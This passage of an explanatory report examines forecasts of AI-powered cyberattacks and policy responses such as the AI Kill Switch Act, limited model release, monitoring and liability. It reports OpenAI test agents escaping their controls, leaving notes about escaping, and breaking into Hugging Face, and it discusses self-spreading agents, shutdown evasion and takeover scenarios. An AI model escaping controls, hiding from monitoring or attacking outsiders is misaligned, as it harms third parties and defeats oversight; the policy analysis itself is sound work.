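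The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, looks further ahead. Its ransomware forecast received the most attention, but headlines reported it less precisely. The agency judged such an attack "highly likely" by 2028, which leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that none will happen. Its press release had the headline *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) changed this to "will face", although its summary included the word "likely".

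The forecast is also easier to fulfil than the headlines suggest. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that consults a model while it runs, which Google had already found in 2025, or an agent that runs the whole attack. Ransomware gangs and AI-powered malware both exist already, so one attack that combined them against a power company or a hospital would fulfil the forecast, even if the attack failed. The NCSC's 80 to 90 per cent is therefore not the chance that an autonomous agent will black out a city.

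The agency also judges that by 2028 China, Russia and others will highly likely "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Anthropic has already linked one group that used its models for espionage to Russia's Midnight Blizzard and another to the Chinese state, so the forecast mainly predicts that these groups will continue and others will join them.

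States can threaten infrastructure without AI. Constantin reports that the UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded. The NCSC's June forecast, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, was about a more ordinary danger, AI exploiting known flaws in old technology at scale.

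The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a more testable forecast when he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He gave no odds, since "real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, but his warning can be checked against the review's figures. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. Horne will have been wrong if the next review's figures are similar and right about the rise if they are much higher, though the totals alone won't show how much of it AI caused.

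In September the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow. The agency's November review predicted that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they control the systems under attack and can change them. Both views can be right if many defenders don't use their advantage. The museum, for example, could install the fix for its ticketing software but hasn't.

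These forecasts mostly support the fear of faster attacks on more targets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks AI is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

### Scenarios with no precedent

The scenario that Aaron Parnas raised, in which AI agents seize military systems, is harder to forecast than ransomware attacks. Forecasters can extrapolate from past ransomware attacks and from agents' test scores, but they have no documented case of an agent taking control of weapons on its own. The NCSC's 2025 assessment gives no probability for such an event. The omission doesn't mean the event is impossible, but the yardstick's percentages for ransomware don't apply to it.

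Some unprecedented scenarios have more evidence behind them than others. Dario Amodei's scenario of a swarm taking over the internet would require agents that spread by themselves, find new flaws, pay for computing and survive attempts to remove them. Researchers have seen the first two abilities separately, in Guan and colleagues' worm, which spread by itself in a sealed network, and in OpenAI's agents, which found new flaws. Nobody has shown an agent doing the other two for long against opposition. To seize a weapons system, an agent would also have to reach it, understand equipment that may not have been covered in its training data, and defeat any checks people had put between a command and a launch. Published tests of hacking ability mostly use ordinary software and office networks, so they are very indirect evidence of whether an agent could do this.

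A government might still reasonably prepare for such an event because the harm would be so great, but it should admit that there is little evidence about how likely it is.

### Matching the proposals to the fears

| Proposal | Fear it mainly addresses | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Attacks nobody asked for, and agents nobody can switch off | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
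| Limited release of models that are good at hacking | Attackers gaining new abilities | In use, with access widening since April |
| Real-time monitoring of agents in Europe | Attacks too fast for people to follow | A think tank's recommendation |
| British AI defences and liability for insecure software | Faster attacks on more targets | Defences funded; consultation on liability planned |
| State inquiries into OpenAI | Attacks nobody asked for | Alabama and Delaware have opened investigations |

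### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu cited the break-in, telling Politico in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". But the draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

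Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. A company would be covered if it sold access to a system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. It would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

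- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

If the department decided that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to slow down or shut down the system. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

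The bill might not have applied to the intrusion that Lieu cites, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. That model ran nearly all the agents in the attack. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the question would probably go to court.

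OpenAI's main problem was that it failed to recognise what its agents were doing. It could have stopped them at any time, so better monitoring during tests would have done more than an off switch to prevent the attack. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI also happened during tests, so the exclusion covers nearly all the documented cases of the behaviour the sponsors want to control.

The power to order a shutdown addresses the fear of an agent that nobody can switch off, which is the fear with the weakest evidence behind it. It also assumes that the developer still controls the system. If Jacob Coxon is right that a model could copy itself to thousands of other computers, its developer could comply with the order while the copies kept running. An off switch should work on the largest models if Matt Tait is right that they can run only in data centres. Requiring companies to keep one would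 then be a precaution that adds fairly little work, since those that host their own models can presumably turn them off already.

The bill would do little about criminals who use agents deliberately. Many such attacks take only hours, and the department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the intelligence community before giving an order. Companies would have to be able to suspend the accounts of users who break the law, but Anthropic and OpenAI already do that.

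The duty to report incidents may prove more useful than the switch, but outsiders would still struggle to find out how often agents get out of control. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws, and Congress would receive a report only after the department had ordered action.

Critics also worry about giving the government so much power. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) ran under a headline warning that officials could shut down AI "on a whim". Under the bill, the department must find that an incident has occurred before it issues an order, the order must be proportionate, and the company can challenge it in a federal appeals court. But the company must obey while its request for reconsideration is pending, and the request fails automatically if the department doesn't answer within five days. The bill also defines "loss of control" broadly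 enough to include a system that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context".

The best reply to this objection is that the White House had already restricted models without such a process. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, an American export-control order in force in early July required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, so it effectively disabled the models for every customer. It evidently didn't last in that form, since Anthropic was offering scans by Mythos 5 in August. Lieu cited the White House's restrictions as a reason to give the government "clear authority and process". Other governments may not find that reassuring. Politico relayed a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

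In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as chair of their caucus on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, when Lieu will be in the majority's leadership.

A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements in these areas. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed on 19 November to keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not yet published the revised bill. Lieu is writing another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Such rules would address the shortage of evidence better than an off switch, provided they also covered incidents during tests and made at least some of the results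 public.

### Limited release and the problem of open-weight models

AI companies can also withhold their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first organisations to get access through Project Glasswing, and in June Anthropic added 150 more in fifteen countries.

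Limited release addresses the fear that AI will give attackers new abilities, and AISI's tests are good evidence that the model's abilities were real. Limited release also seems to have kept the most capable models from at least one criminal, who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. But it can't prevent accidents inside the laboratories. OpenAI's experimental model and Anthropic's research model both attacked outsiders, although neither ever went on sale.

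Open-weight models limit what any of these measures can achieve. When people run a model on their own computers, no company can ban them, and the developer can't switch off their copy even if a government orders it to. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model may not delay attackers for long.

Lieu answered in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the urgent problem is "advanced closed-weight models", which he said were already hacking other companies without permission. He was right about the incidents disclosed by then. They are a reason to regulate AI laboratories, but they don't show that the bill would stop criminals. His bill might also apply to a large company that sells access to an open-weight model on its own servers, and some attackers depend on such services because they can't run a large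 model themselves.

A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have been much slower. Limited release therefore works best for software whose makers can fix it quickly and update users' copies automatically.

Critics also describe limited release and safety rules as regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The Kill Switch Act is a poor example, because its revenue threshold exempts small companies and puts the whole burden on the largest. The criticism is stronger against limited release, because a company that decides who may use its best model can favour big customers. The early partners in Anthropic's programme included some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic can reply that those companies maintain software that billions of people use, but a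 small security company that needs the same model to compete has reason to want someone else to set the criteria for access.

### Monitoring and better defences

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to develop a strategy for monitoring AI agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. They worry that agents act too fast for rules built around human attackers. They think Europe must adapt "not within decades but within years", a longer timetable than the Five Eyes' "months".

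The evidence supports the monitoring proposal more because so little is known about attackers' use of agents than because of the speed of attacks. The European Commission still hasn't said which tasks its attackers delegated to their software, and no agency has published a count of attacks that involved agents. Monitoring could provide this information, although monitoring agents across the internet would also collect a lot of information about their users. The export-control order strengthened the argument about dependence on America by showing that European defenders could lose access to a model overnight.

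British plans address the fear with the most evidence behind it, that attackers will exploit ordinary weaknesses faster. Martin reports that the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks. A new £70 million centre will use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. In a pilot on the government's own networks, AI found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Fixing them makes attacks harder whichever model the attacker uses, so these plans avoid the weakness that open-weight models create in the Kill Switch Act. But finding flaws has so far been the easy part of AI defence, and agents that block attacks automatically will sometimes block legitimate work.

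The government also plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. The maker of the museum's ticketing software may lose little if a flaw lets a thief in, and liability would give it a reason to find the flaw before release. Liability would be harder to justify here, because the maker published a fix months ago and the museum ignored it. If companies had to pay even after publishing a fix, they might stop selling to customers who are slow to update.

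### Who is responsible when the agent chose the steps

Several American states are examining who is responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. On 3 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The records they wanted included the notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama announced an investigation on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, has since subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

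A subpoena lets the states demand records that OpenAI would rather not share, which METR couldn't do when it investigated the incident. If the states publish what they learn, they could settle questions that METR left open after six days at OpenAI's offices, such as who knew about the agents' earlier escapes. The subpoena doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the law.

The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so an agent can't be a defendant. Responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it, and it depends largely on what they intended. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Since the Morris worm, it has been applied to programs that go further than their authors wanted. Morris, who wrote the worm, argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but in 1991 an appeals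 court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

By the same reasoning, a person who orders a delegated attack gains little legal protection by leaving the details to an agent. The thief who names the museum as the target and goes to bed still intends a break-in, even if the agent chooses to exploit the ticketing flaw. Intent is harder to prove if the agent also breaks into the payroll firm. Prosecutors would have to argue that the thief meant the agent to break into whatever it found useful, and the thief's instructions would be important evidence.

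Intent is much harder to establish in an undirected attack. The tourist board that asked for visitor figures didn't want anyone to break into the museum. OpenAI's staff told their agents to attack practice programs, and nothing published suggests that they wanted an attack on Hugging Face. Some critics still want criminal charges, but where those charges require intent, a civil claim for negligence looks more promising. To win one, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses.

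Plenty of evidence would support such a claim. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, had not monitored the agents' reasoning during these tests, and had let the tests resume after agents took control of an internal service. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." Courts sometimes excuse a careless party when an unforeseeable event intervenes, so OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw and then made choices nobody had foreseen. But its staff had known since May that agents were getting online, and the agents' whole task was hacking, so an attack on an outsider was not hard to foresee.

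A company is also unlikely to escape liability by blaming its agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, although the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The case was a small claim about a plane ticket, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a judge seems unlikely to be more sympathetic to a company whose software has broken into someone's network.

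The rule about removing safeguards works less well when several parties share responsibility. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, a volunteer strips out its safeguards, another builds an agent framework, and the tourist board uses the result without knowing any of this. Each could blame someone else, and the museum might be able to identify only the tourist board, which understood the least. If an outsider had planted hidden instructions for the agent, that person would be the obvious culprit but might be impossible to find.

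Csernatoni and Pawlak found a similar difficulty on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each, which makes it harder to trace an agent's actions to a person. If one of those agents broke into the museum, investigators would have to find out who owned it and what the owner had asked it to do before a court could decide who was liable.
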